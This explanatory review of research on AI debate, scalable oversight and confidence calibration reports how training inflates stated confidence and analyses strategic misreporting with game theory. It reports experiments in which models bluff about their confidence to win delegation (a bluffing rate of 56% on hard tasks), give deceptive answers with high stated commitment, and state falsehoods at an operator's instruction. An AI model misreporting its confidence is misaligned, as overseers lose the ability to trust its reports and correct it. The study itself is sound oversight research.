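Later experiments show more clearly when an opponent helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem. A second copy of the model acted as critic and could agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic.

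The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions. They also read samples of transcripts to see how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
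| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped three of the five judges. In those three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objection as testimony. Both judges also checked less when a critic was present. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pair was 7.3 points.

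The gains came mainly from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It had been rejecting too many correct solutions, and the largest change in its verdicts was that it accepted more of them.

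*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a plainer account of the same experiments, describes a case where checking worked. The task was to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The proposer's code rejected inputs only if s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. The judge accepted the code without a critic, after running through the sample inputs. When there was a critic, the judge worked out the minimum for itself, tried n = 3 and s = 3, where the sum has to be at least 5, and rejected the code.

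In one failed case, the critic correctly pointed out that the proposer's code gave a wrong answer for n = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a table of checks that included a special rule for n = 0, which the code did not contain, and dismissed the objection with high confidence. A transcript can therefore contain both a correct objection and apparent verification even though the judge has not checked anything.

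The distinction matters for stated confidence because "I am 95% sure" can only be testimony, and the bank officer can't check it against the loan agreement. The officer can check "Clause 31 withdraws the permission for collateral" by reading one clause, however hesitantly the critic says it. A judge that checks such claims should have less need to rely on the critic's tone, though Elasky and colleagues did not vary how certain the critic sounded.

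Their explanation also rests on only five pairs of models. In every pair, either both conditions held or both failed, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. The successful judges ended up within three points of their critic's macro-F1, so they were about as reliable as that critic. The critics weren't instructed to mislead, and a judge that follows an honest critic this closely might not catch a dishonest one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports mixed results for AI judges, which fits the view that an opponent alone isn't enough.

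A judge may defer to testimony even after checking a claim itself. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that could directly inspect the results of an AI agent's work. The agent had moved 200 rows of data to a new database. Both judges confirmed that all 200 had arrived, but one had also received a false assessment from a supposed expert. That judge accepted the expert's assessment and failed the agent, scoring its work 0.70, while the other judge gave it 0.99.

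## Does ordinary training make models overstate their confidence?

The people in the trivia games relied on confident wording, and AI judges marked down hedged answers even when those answers were correct. Developers train language models on judgments like these, which could teach a model to sound surer than its accuracy warrants, even if nobody intends it.

### From a rater's preference to a confident model

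A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model, called the reward model, usually scores the language model's answers. The reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. An optimiser then adjusts the language model to raise those scores.

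Suppose a bank's AI assistant is right 60% of the time about contract questions that raters can't check. It can write "Clause 14 permits the sale" or "Clause 14 probably permits the sale". If raters slightly prefer the first version, whether or not it is true, the reward model learns to score it higher, and training pushes the assistant to drop "probably" everywhere. Accuracy stays at 60%, while readers' confidence in the answers rises towards 100%. Raters could reverse this by heavily penalising confident errors, but only if they could spot the errors.

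*Relying on the Unreliable* provides early evidence from the preference data behind one open reward model, where hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters therefore seem to have preferred plain assertions to both.

These differences are small, and the wording may not have caused them. When the researchers tested nine chat models from 2023 on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and confidently worded ones 53%. If the preference data followed the same pattern, raters may have rejected hedged answers because more of them were wrong.

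A test of the reward model avoids this problem. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities with only the start of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Reward models commonly convert a score gap of d into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d) that raters would prefer the higher-scoring text, so the gap between plain and hedged openings implies a 99.7% chance that raters would prefer the plain one. A slight tendency in the data had apparently become a strong one in the reward model, although raters would rarely have seen fragments like these.

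The language models changed in the same direction. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the supervised version used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF version did the reverse. The chat models rarely used either by default. When prompts encouraged them to explain their reasoning or express their certainty, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges.

The researchers also tested how such errors affect users. In a 50-question version of the trivia game, players saw the agent's full answers and learned whether each decision was right. One group of 25 saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions, and relied on confident wrong answers 73% of the time. Their accuracy was 76% in those early rounds and only 86% in the later ones, when the agent's wording matched its accuracy. Another group, which saw five hedged right answers instead, recovered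 to 98% in the later rounds. As in Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, confident wrong answers did more lasting damage than hedged right ones.

### When the reward applies to the number itself

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the reward model's preference more cleanly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They gave one copy of each answer a confidence score from 7 to 10 and an identical copy a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher confidence score, even when raters had originally rejected the answer.

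Leng and colleagues then trained small models with RLHF in two ways. In the ordinary version, no prompt asked for a confidence score. In the other, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, so the reward model's bias could act directly on the score. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without reasoning first. The last column adds calibration error to accuracy, which gives average confidence if the model was overconfident throughout.

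| Training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | AUC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 | 93% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 | 94% |
| RLHF with confidence scores in some prompts | 77.5% | 0.22 | 0.51 | Nearly 100% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary RLHF worsened calibration, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, RLHF lowered calibration error in nine of 12 comparisons with the supervised model. The supervised model's confidence was already near the maximum, so it could not rise much, and gains in accuracy often narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

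The version that rewarded confidence scores raised calibration error in nine of the 12 comparisons. On school mathematics questions answered without reasoning, the model was right 10.5% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.895 and an AUC of exactly 0.5. These figures imply that it gave nearly every answer the maximum score. As with Model C, subtracting a constant from the scores can't make them distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

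### What later research has confirmed and revised

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared base and fully trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. They first computed the models' confidence from token probabilities. The average calibration error was 0.06 for the base models and 0.22 for the trained ones in their usual chat format. Most of the increase came from training, and the chat format added about 0.03. The increase varied widely across models, with the error rising from 0.06 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.06 to 0.42 for Gemma 3 4B.

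The models' stated percentages also got worse, though they were poorly calibrated from the start. When the researchers asked how likely each of the four options was to be right, the average calibration error rose from 0.39 to 0.61. So base models' token probabilities may be well calibrated while the percentages they state are not. The comparison groups all training after the base model into one step, so it can't show how much of the harm came from training on human preferences.

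The trained models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared in the user's message. The difference averaged 18 points for percentages and 27 points for verbal ratings such as "high". An overseer who asks a model how sure it is of the answer it just gave will therefore tend to get a higher rating.

Training may produce overconfidence even without human raters. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) contrasts supervised training, which matches the frequencies in the data, with reinforcement learning, which maximises reward. If "yes" is right for 70% of the questions a model cannot tell apart, supervised training does best when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7. Under reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that says "yes" with probability p has an expected reward of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3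 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 1. The model ends up answering "yes" every time, so repeated samples agree perfectly even though the answers are right only 70% of the time.

Developers now train models extensively on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that overconfidence is a structural consequence of this training because it rewards whole answers for correctness. The training can inflate computed confidence as well as stated confidence, so measuring agreement among samples doesn't fully protect an overseer.

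Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing over expressing uncertainty. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score zero, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth making.

Two other experiments complicate the claim that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of chance events. GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, pushed the predictions towards 0 and 1, with a calibration error of 0.24. Two other algorithms, and GRPO without one of its normalisation steps, kept the error below 0.01. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), models trained with GRPO were about 3% more accurate than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but most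 of their confidence values stayed near 1. Their confidence looked almost the same as before training, so the overconfidence already existed and GRPO failed to correct it.

Rewarding confident statements can produce them, and rewarding only correctness can make a model's answers more uniform than its accuracy justifies. Whether either happens depends on the algorithm, what the reward measures and how overconfident the model already was. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated stated confidence to a small set of internal components that don't respond to whether the answer is correct. It examined only instruction-tuned models, so it can't show whether training created those components.

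### Two debaters who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, found a way to detect overconfidence without knowing who is right. Ten models from early 2025 or earlier, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated six policy motions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, the debaters privately stated their chance of winning from 0 to 100, which the prompts described as a bet, and explained their reasoning.

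Exactly one debater wins each debate, so the two true chances of winning must add up to 100%. Two calibrated debaters might still both say 60% in a particular debate, because each writes its current speech without seeing the opponent's and so has slightly different information. But over many debates, the average confidence of calibrated debaters must be 50%, because half of all debaters win.

Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates between different models and 60 in each of three set-ups where a model debated an identical copy of itself.

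| Set-up | Opening confidence | After rebuttal | Closing confidence | Debates where both ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Identical copies, told the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Identical copies, able to see each other's bets | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

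The average bet in debates between different models was 23 points too high at the start and 33 points too high at the end. Confidence rose on average in every set-up, even after the prompt had stated the correct chance, although reading the opponent's arguments should have lowered confidence about as often as it raised it.

In the debates between identical copies, each model was told in its prompt that its opponent was equally capable, so it could not reasonably have believed it was the stronger debater. Human debaters also overestimate their chances. Prasad and Nguyen cite research in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did.

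The bets measure confidence in winning, not in being right, and policy motions have no answer key. Prasad and Nguyen tried using AI judges to pick the winners, but the judges disagreed with each other and with their own earlier verdicts. The averages don't depend on those verdicts, and they still show that a judge who saw both sides bet 80% would learn very little about which side to believe.

### A mistaken estimate or an advocate's role?

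A lawyer may tell a jury that a case is beyond doubt while privately rating it at 60%. A debating model's stated confidence of 80% could be a similar exaggeration, or it could be the model's actual estimate. The distinction matters because instructions might stop a model from playing a role but won't necessarily correct a wrong estimate.

An advocate has a reason to state more confidence in public than in private, so one test is whether models bet higher when their opponent can see the bet. In debates between identical copies of a model, opening bets averaged 64.1% when they were private and 63.5% when the opponent could see them, a difference well within chance. The models showed no sign of raising their bets for an audience.

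Prasad and Nguyen also compared each bet with the private reasoning that accompanied it. When the reasoning contained a number, that number did not match the bet in 17.6% of cases with private bets and 20.4% with public ones. In most mismatches, the bet was higher, and some models wrote that they were betting strategically. This looks like deliberate overstatement, but it was too rare to explain most of the inflation. However, fewer than half of the models' written explanations contained a number, and the explanations may not reflect how the models arrived at their bets.

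When the prompt told debaters to consider why their opponent might win, their confidence rose by only 3 points during the debate, compared with 10 or 11 normally. This smaller rise would be expected if the models had been failing to weigh the opposing arguments, but the instruction could also have made them less committed to the role.

In all of these tests, the model is still partly in its role as a debater. Even when it bets privately, it has just written a speech for one side. A better test would give the finished transcript to a fresh copy of the model, with no side to defend, and ask for each debater's chance of winning. If that copy gave about 50% where the debaters gave 75%, the role would be inflating the debaters' estimates. Researchers could then reward the debaters only for accurate bets. If this removed the inflation, it was probably advocacy, but any that persisted would look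 more like a sincere mistake.

Models can assert things because a role calls for it. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 reports that, under pressure, the model complies more often than recent Claude models when operators tell it to state claims it knows are false and it judges the harm to be low. The debate experiment doesn't show whether a model might also overstate its confidence for its own gain.

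### How well calibrated are current models?

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* has models state their confidence in each answer to 2,500 very hard academic questions. It reports root-mean-square calibration error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. The table shows some results as of May 2026, taken from the encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*.

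| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | 67 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scores about the same as a model that states 97% confidence in every answer and gets 46% right. When the test first came out, calibration errors exceeded 80 points and accuracy was below 10%, so models have improved on both. But the two don't always improve together. By November 2026, the leaderboard included a model with 46.5% accuracy, almost the same as Gemini's, and a calibration error of 20 points, less than half of Gemini's.

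These calibration errors probably overstate how overconfident models are on ordinary questions. Contributors could submit only questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly, which favours topics where a model is likely to be confidently wrong. The models in the table are also no longer the newest. The leaderboard lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more recent model, but no calibration error.

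System cards, the reports developers publish with new models, are less helpful. None from 2026 appears to give a calibration score for stated confidence. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. These results are evidence about when the model chooses to answer, but they don't show whether it is right 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

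In a newer test, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis for which it put its chance of success at 50% or more. Its average stated chance of success was 61.7%, and it succeeded on 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better). It would have scored 0.092 by stating 10.3% every time, and 0.25 by stating 50%.

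Part of this gap may come from letting the model choose the problems. Even if its estimates were too high as often as too low, the problems that passed the 50% threshold would tend to be ones with estimates that were too high. The same thing can happen in open consultancy, where a model picks the answer it will defend. But 51 points is a large gap, and an overseer who relies on the model's selections is exposed to all of it, whatever the cause.

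Broader tests have had more encouraging results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that two had better Brier scores than its human tester. Calibration generally improved with model size and more reasoning, but the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better than older ones.

### Why a varying bias is hard to correct

Ordinary training can make a model's stated confidence mislead an overseer without anyone intending it. Raters choose the answers that seem best to them, the optimiser works as designed, and the model need not represent the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. The bank officer who reads "95% sure" still receives an inflated number. Checking the model for signs of deception would not reveal the problem, because no deception is involved.

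A uniform bias would be fairly easy to handle, because an overseer could measure it on questions with known answers and subtract it elsewhere. It also wouldn't change how answers rank by confidence, unless it pushed several scores to 100%.

But the bias varies with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 85% on easy contract questions, where 95% of its answers are right, and 80% on hard ones, where 50% are right. With equal numbers of each, its average confidence is 82.5% and its accuracy is 72.5%. If an overseer subtracts the ten-point difference from every stated confidence, the results are 75% on the easy questions and 70% on the hard ones. The average is now correct,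 but the overseer still trusts the hard answers far too much.

Testing the model only on questions people can check could make matters worse. Those questions are likely to be the easier ones, where this model looks underconfident by ten points. An overseer who corrected for this by adding ten points to every confidence statement would read 80% on hard questions as 90%, when the model is right half the time. A model can therefore look trustworthy on checkable questions and be overconfident on the rest without deliberately building a good record.

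To correct for difficulty, the overseer would need to know which questions are hard for the model, and a weak judge often can't tell. The right correction also depends on the topic. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that models make up more false information about rare medical conditions, where training data is sparse and expert knowledge matters most. A correction measured on common diseases would be too small for rare ones.

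The correction may not transfer between models either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow task, identifying which answer came from a teenager. For five of them, stated confidence was unrelated to whether the model was right, or was higher when it was wrong. Average confidence differed greatly and reliably between models, so a confidence figure was better evidence of which model had answered than of whether it was right. An overseer who has learned how to interpret one model's "90%" would have to relearn this when the developer replaces the model.

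## When does a model gain by misreporting its confidence?

A model that training has made overconfident misleads the judge unintentionally. In strategic miscalibration, the model reports a confidence that differs from its own estimate because the report affects what it gains. Suppose the consultant in the warehouse case estimates that its answer is 40% likely to be right. It tells the bank officer it is 95% sure because the officer will then approve the sale. Teaching this model to estimate its chances better wouldn't help, because it would still gain by misreporting them.

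### What a free claim can convey

Economists call a message cheap talk when the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it commits nobody to anything and it can't be verified. "I am 95% sure" is cheap talk whenever the judge can't check the answer. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic analysis. A well-informed sender sends a signal to a receiver, whose action then determines how well both of them do. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The receiver can learn more when the two sides' preferences are closer.

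*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version of the formal model, which shows why a judge can't rely on exact confidence figures. Suppose an AI model has access to its true chance of being right, which could be anything from 0% to 100%. The judge aims to match its trust to that chance, but the model's payoff is highest when the judge's trust is 12 points above it. If the judge took exact figures at face value, a model with a 50% chance of being right would report 62%. If the judge learned to subtract 12 points, the model would add 24.

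A coarser report can still be truthful. Suppose the model reports only whether its chance of being right is below or above 26%, and the judge assumes the middle of the range, which is 13% or 63%. A model at exactly 26% gains most if the judge assumes 38%. Both assumptions miss 38% by 25 points, so it gains equally from either report. Models above 26% gain more from the higher report and models below it gain more from the lower one, so all of them report truthfully, but the judge learns only which range applies. If the model gained most from an overestimate of one point instead of 12, it could truthfully report which of seven ranges its chance fell in. If that overestimate were 25 points or more, the judge would learn nothing.

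A model that gains only when the judge accepts its answer has a more extreme interest, because it benefits from acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study such senders and find that they gain credibility by degrading the information that would serve them. If one claim reliably won more acceptances than another, every sender would make it, and it would stop being informative. So when the judge can only accept or reject, both claims must be equally likely to win acceptance. Stated confidence can sway a rational judge only if something else makes it informative, such as a reputation the model could lose or a chance that the model is honest.

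In *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025) found that incentives to persuade made people 25 to 29 percentage points more likely to use words instead of numbers. In one experiment, members of the public communicated probabilities, and in another, academic researchers described findings to policymakers. The senders slanted their words more than their numbers, and the receivers were persuaded. A model with the same incentive might prefer "almost certainly" to "95%", though these senders were all human.

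### How much bluffing a judge will tolerate

Suppose 60% of a model's tasks are easy and the rest are hard. The model succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, and it can distinguish the two kinds. It reports either "high confidence" or "low confidence". The judge accepts the work if its chance of success is above 70% and otherwise gives the task to an expert.

| Hard tasks that the model reports as "high" | Chance of success after "high" | Tasks accepted out of 100 | Accepted tasks that fail |
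|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60 | 6 |
| 56% | 74% | 82 | 22 |
| All | 66% | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the model reports "high" on all 60 easy tasks and about 22 of the 40 hard ones. It succeeds on 54 of the easy tasks and about 7 of the hard ones, which makes 61 successes out of 82, or 74%. That is still above 70%, so the judge is right to keep accepting, even though it now accepts more than three times as many failures.

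The judge would tolerate bluffing on up to 75% of the hard tasks. A model that could commit to a rate just below that would get almost 90 tasks accepted. But as long as the judge accepts "high" reports, the model gains from bluffing on each remaining hard task too. If it bluffs on all of them, a "high" report carries no information, the judge stops accepting, and the model gets no tasks accepted, compared with 60 if it had reported honestly.

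A more capable model can falsely report "high" confidence more often and still have the judge accept its reports. If 70% of its tasks were easy, it would succeed on 72% of all its tasks, and the judge would accept every "high" report even if the model always reported "high".

### The Confidence Game

The example leaves out reputation, so a model that bluffs and fails faces no later consequences. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) adds it. In each of two rounds, a user has one task, an AI agent reports its confidence, and the user either delegates the task or does it personally.

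In the version used in the experiments, a completed task is worth 1.00 to the user. The user can always complete it personally, with effort valued at 0.50. Delegating costs a fee of 0.10 and works only if the agent succeeds, so delegating is the better choice when the agent's chance of success is above 60%. The agent collects the fee whether it succeeds or fails.

The agent privately learns whether its chance of success is 85% (an easy task) or 15% (a hard one), and reports one of those two figures. Honest agents always report the true figure, while strategic agents report whichever earns them more. More able agents get easy tasks 80% of the time, and less able ones 20%. The user doesn't know which kind of agent this is, and sees whether it succeeded only after delegating. A failure after a high report could therefore mean that a strategic agent overstated its chance or that an honest agent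 was unlucky.

Honest reporting can't be an equilibrium in this game. If the user expects every agent to tell the truth, a failure after a high report looks like bad luck and does no harm to the agent's reputation. A strategic agent with a hard task can then report 85%, collect the fee and lose nothing when it fails. The user's belief that agents are honest is what makes lying free. (The proof assumes that the two sides don't settle on a way of playing the last round that is worse for both.)

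How much the agent inflates depends on what a failure would do to its reputation:

- If the user would still trust the agent after a failure, it bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future.
- If a failure would end that trust but a success would preserve it, the agent weighs this round's fee against an 85% chance of losing the next one. Bluffing on every hard task pays if w is greater than 0.85 × (1 − w), where w is the weight it gives to the present round. That means a weight above 0.46.
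- If the user would stop trusting the agent after delegating on a high report, even a successful one, full inflation pays only when the present round counts for more than the next.

An agent whose concern for the future exceeds these thresholds still bluffs on some hard tasks. If strategic agents never bluffed, the user would again attribute failures to bad luck, and bluffing would carry no penalty. Within this range, making the agent more patient changes only how often the user forgives a failure, not how often the agent bluffs.

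These results assume that the user delegates after high reports and not after low ones. An agent can gain by understating its confidence on an easy task only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make a high report the better sign, because they report high confidence on every easy task. Strategic agents can reverse this only if the user believes that they outnumber the honest ones. Even then, strategic agents also overstate their confidence on some hard tasks.

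### What a language model did in the game

Arghal and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, play the agent. They told it its true chance of success, so it couldn't misreport out of ignorance. They tried 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the present round, with 20 easy and 20 hard tasks for each. The model reported high confidence on 98.3% of the easy tasks and 56.0% of the hard ones. In 75 of the 100 combinations, it bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks.

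The prompt described the model as strategic, explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth, and told it to maximise its total payoff. The experiment therefore shows how a model pursues the incentive when told to, but not whether it would do so without that instruction.

In the cases where theory called for bluffing on every hard task because the present round counted heavily, the model bluffed on only 72%. It seems to have bluffed less because its predictions about the user were too pessimistic. Where the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance at 68% on average, and where its reputation was safe whatever happened, it expected less than half of the next fee. When its predictions favoured one report over the other, it chose that report 95% of the time, so a model that predicts judges better might bluff more.

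The rate also varied widely with the wording of the prompt. It was 56% when the prompt asked the model to predict its payoffs before choosing a report, and ranged from 62% to 86% with four other wordings.

The researchers then gave the same model real mathematics questions without telling it its chance of being right. It answered each question twice, once when asked plainly and once as the agent in the game. The table covers 1,088 pairs of answers, drawn from 478 questions.

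| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence on right answers minus wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 0.90 or more | 0.868 | 0.740 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but most of the increase came from the model getting more questions wrong. Its stated confidence rose by 3.5 points, while its accuracy fell by 6.1. Arghal and colleagues don't know why accuracy fell. The drop stayed about the same size when they shortened the game prompt, lifted its length limit or removed its instruction to reason. So the doubled gap is weak evidence that the incentive made the model exaggerate.

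The loss of discrimination is more worrying for a judge. The gap between the model's average confidence on right and wrong answers halved, and more than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1.0. Suppose a judge had learned from plain questions that answers reported with confidence of 0.90 or more are right 87% of the time. In the game, answers with such reports would be right only 74% of the time, and the judge could not detect the change from the reports alone.

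### Why scepticism recovers only part of the loss

Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the 56% bluffing rate would hurt the user. They measured this against what a user gains from having an honest agent instead of no agent. A user who takes a strategic agent's reports at face value loses 68% of that gain. A user who knows exactly how often strategic agents bluff still loses about 48%.

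The earlier example shows how knowledge can fail to help. Suppose a successful task is worth 1 to the judge, a failure is worth 0, and a task sent to the expert is worth 0.70 after the expert's fee. Without the model, the judge sends every task to the expert and gets 0.70 per task. An honest model raises this to 0.82, so its advice is worth 0.12 per task.

When the model bluffs on 56% of hard tasks, the judge gets only 0.73 and loses three quarters of the benefit. A judge who knows about the bluffing can't do any better, because the bluffs, about 22 of the 82 "high" reports, look the same as the others, and accepting all 82 is still better than rejecting them all.

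Knowing that the model bluffs does help the judge when the bluffing is worse. If the model reports "high" on every task, a trusting judge accepts everything and gets 0.66, which is worse than having no model. A judge who knows about the bluffing goes back to the expert and gets 0.70, recovering only 0.04 of the 0.16 lost.

In the Confidence Game, users who already trust the agent have the least to gain from scepticism. A user who thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is honest cannot recover 59% of the loss, and at a 90% chance this rises to 95%. Scepticism can also leave users worse off. If every agent is strategic but more than 73% are able, a trusting user does better on average than one who knows how often agents bluff but underestimates their ability.

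A larger share of able agents reduces the harm from misreporting but does not eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, a trusting user would be better off with no agent if fewer than 64% of agents are able. Even if all of them are able, the user loses 36% of what honest agents would have provided.

The 68% loss was calculated rather than observed. The experiment measured only the first round, and the calculation assumes that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second round, which accounts for about two thirds of the loss. It also assumes that less able agents bluff as often as a model described as able. In a smaller test, describing the model as less able lowered its bluffing rate by 11 percentage points. However, the 68% comes from the prompt wording that produced the smallest loss of those tested, and the most damaging wording produced a loss of 85%.

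### Do models always blur what they know?

In a larger experiment, models with a stake in the outcome inflated their reports but still revealed almost everything they knew. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the sender in Sobel and Crawford's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it to a receiver. The model's payoff was highest if the receiver's estimate was slightly above the true number.

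The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias. A model that saw 0.40 and wanted the receiver to be 0.12 too high would typically report 0.52. The researchers scored the messages on a scale where 0 means no information and 1 means full information. The models scored between 0.82 and 0.96 when they had a bias, while the most informative equilibria scored between 0.18 and 0.53. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. (One of the eight, Llama-3.3-70B, broke the message format too often for the pooled results.)

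A judge who knows about a constant bias like this can subtract it. In the two-value version of the Confidence Game, the judge can't do this because a bluffing model reports 85% instead of 15%, and 85% is also what an honest model reports on an easy task. But the model's reports became less informative even on the mathematics questions, where it could give any number from 0 to 1.

The incentives may explain the difference. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages as the receiver, so it could correct for a constant exaggeration. Being vague would have hurt the models more than it helped them. The researchers point out that their results therefore don't show what models would do when vagueness benefits them.

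Newer models seem able to be strategically vague. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other four models almost never did.

A model may also answer a different question from the one the judge meant. Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, asked three open-weight models how likely each of their answers was to be true (belief) and how firmly they could defend it (commitment). When a prompt told the models to give false answers, their reported belief fell further than their reported commitment. Several models showed the same pattern when they gave deceptive answers in scenarios that created pressure to mislead but didn't ask for falsehoods. A model asked "How sure are you?" could report either figure, and reporting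 commitment would make the judge more likely to accept its answer.

Asad and colleagues also showed people pairs of deceptive answers. In 78% of the pairs, people said they would be more likely to follow the answer for which the model had reported higher commitment. Those answers may also have been better argued, so this doesn't isolate the effect of confidence. A model's report of its own belief is also only another statement, which may differ from any internal estimate.

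### From a paying user to an overseer

In the Confidence Game, the agent earns a fee when the user delegates. Approval plays a similar role in oversight, since some forms of debate training turn a judge's votes into reward. But a model rewarded for approval in training doesn't necessarily seek approval when it writes a report. It may simply have learned a confident style. The debaters that Prasad and Nguyen studied were competing to win, yet they gave almost the same odds of winning in private as when their opponent could see the odds. There is still little evidence that models inflate their confidence for gain without being told to.

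A model can gain by misreporting its confidence even when it is rewarded for accuracy as well as approval. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses a form of scalable oversight in which a model's confidence report earns a reward for accuracy and also determines whether the overseer approves its action. Suppose the overseer approves actions reported at 70% confidence or above. A model that is 65% confident loses very little accuracy reward by reporting 70%, and it gains approval. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the overseer can't avoid this by designing a better approval rule. Whenever it is possible to perfectly separate the actions worth approving from the rest, the best approval rule gives some models a reason to misreport.

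The game's main restraint on bluffing is that the user sees the result of every delegated task. The bank officer, like many overseers, may not see every result. An undiscovered bluff doesn't hurt the model's reputation, so the theory suggests that models would inflate their confidence more in such cases than in the game. The officer might still grow suspicious of a model that never expresses doubt.

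Small exaggerations of confidence are hard to detect even when outcomes are known. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed grows with the inverse square of the exaggeration. If about 100 checked answers are usually enough to detect a ten-point exaggeration, a five-point one would take about 400.

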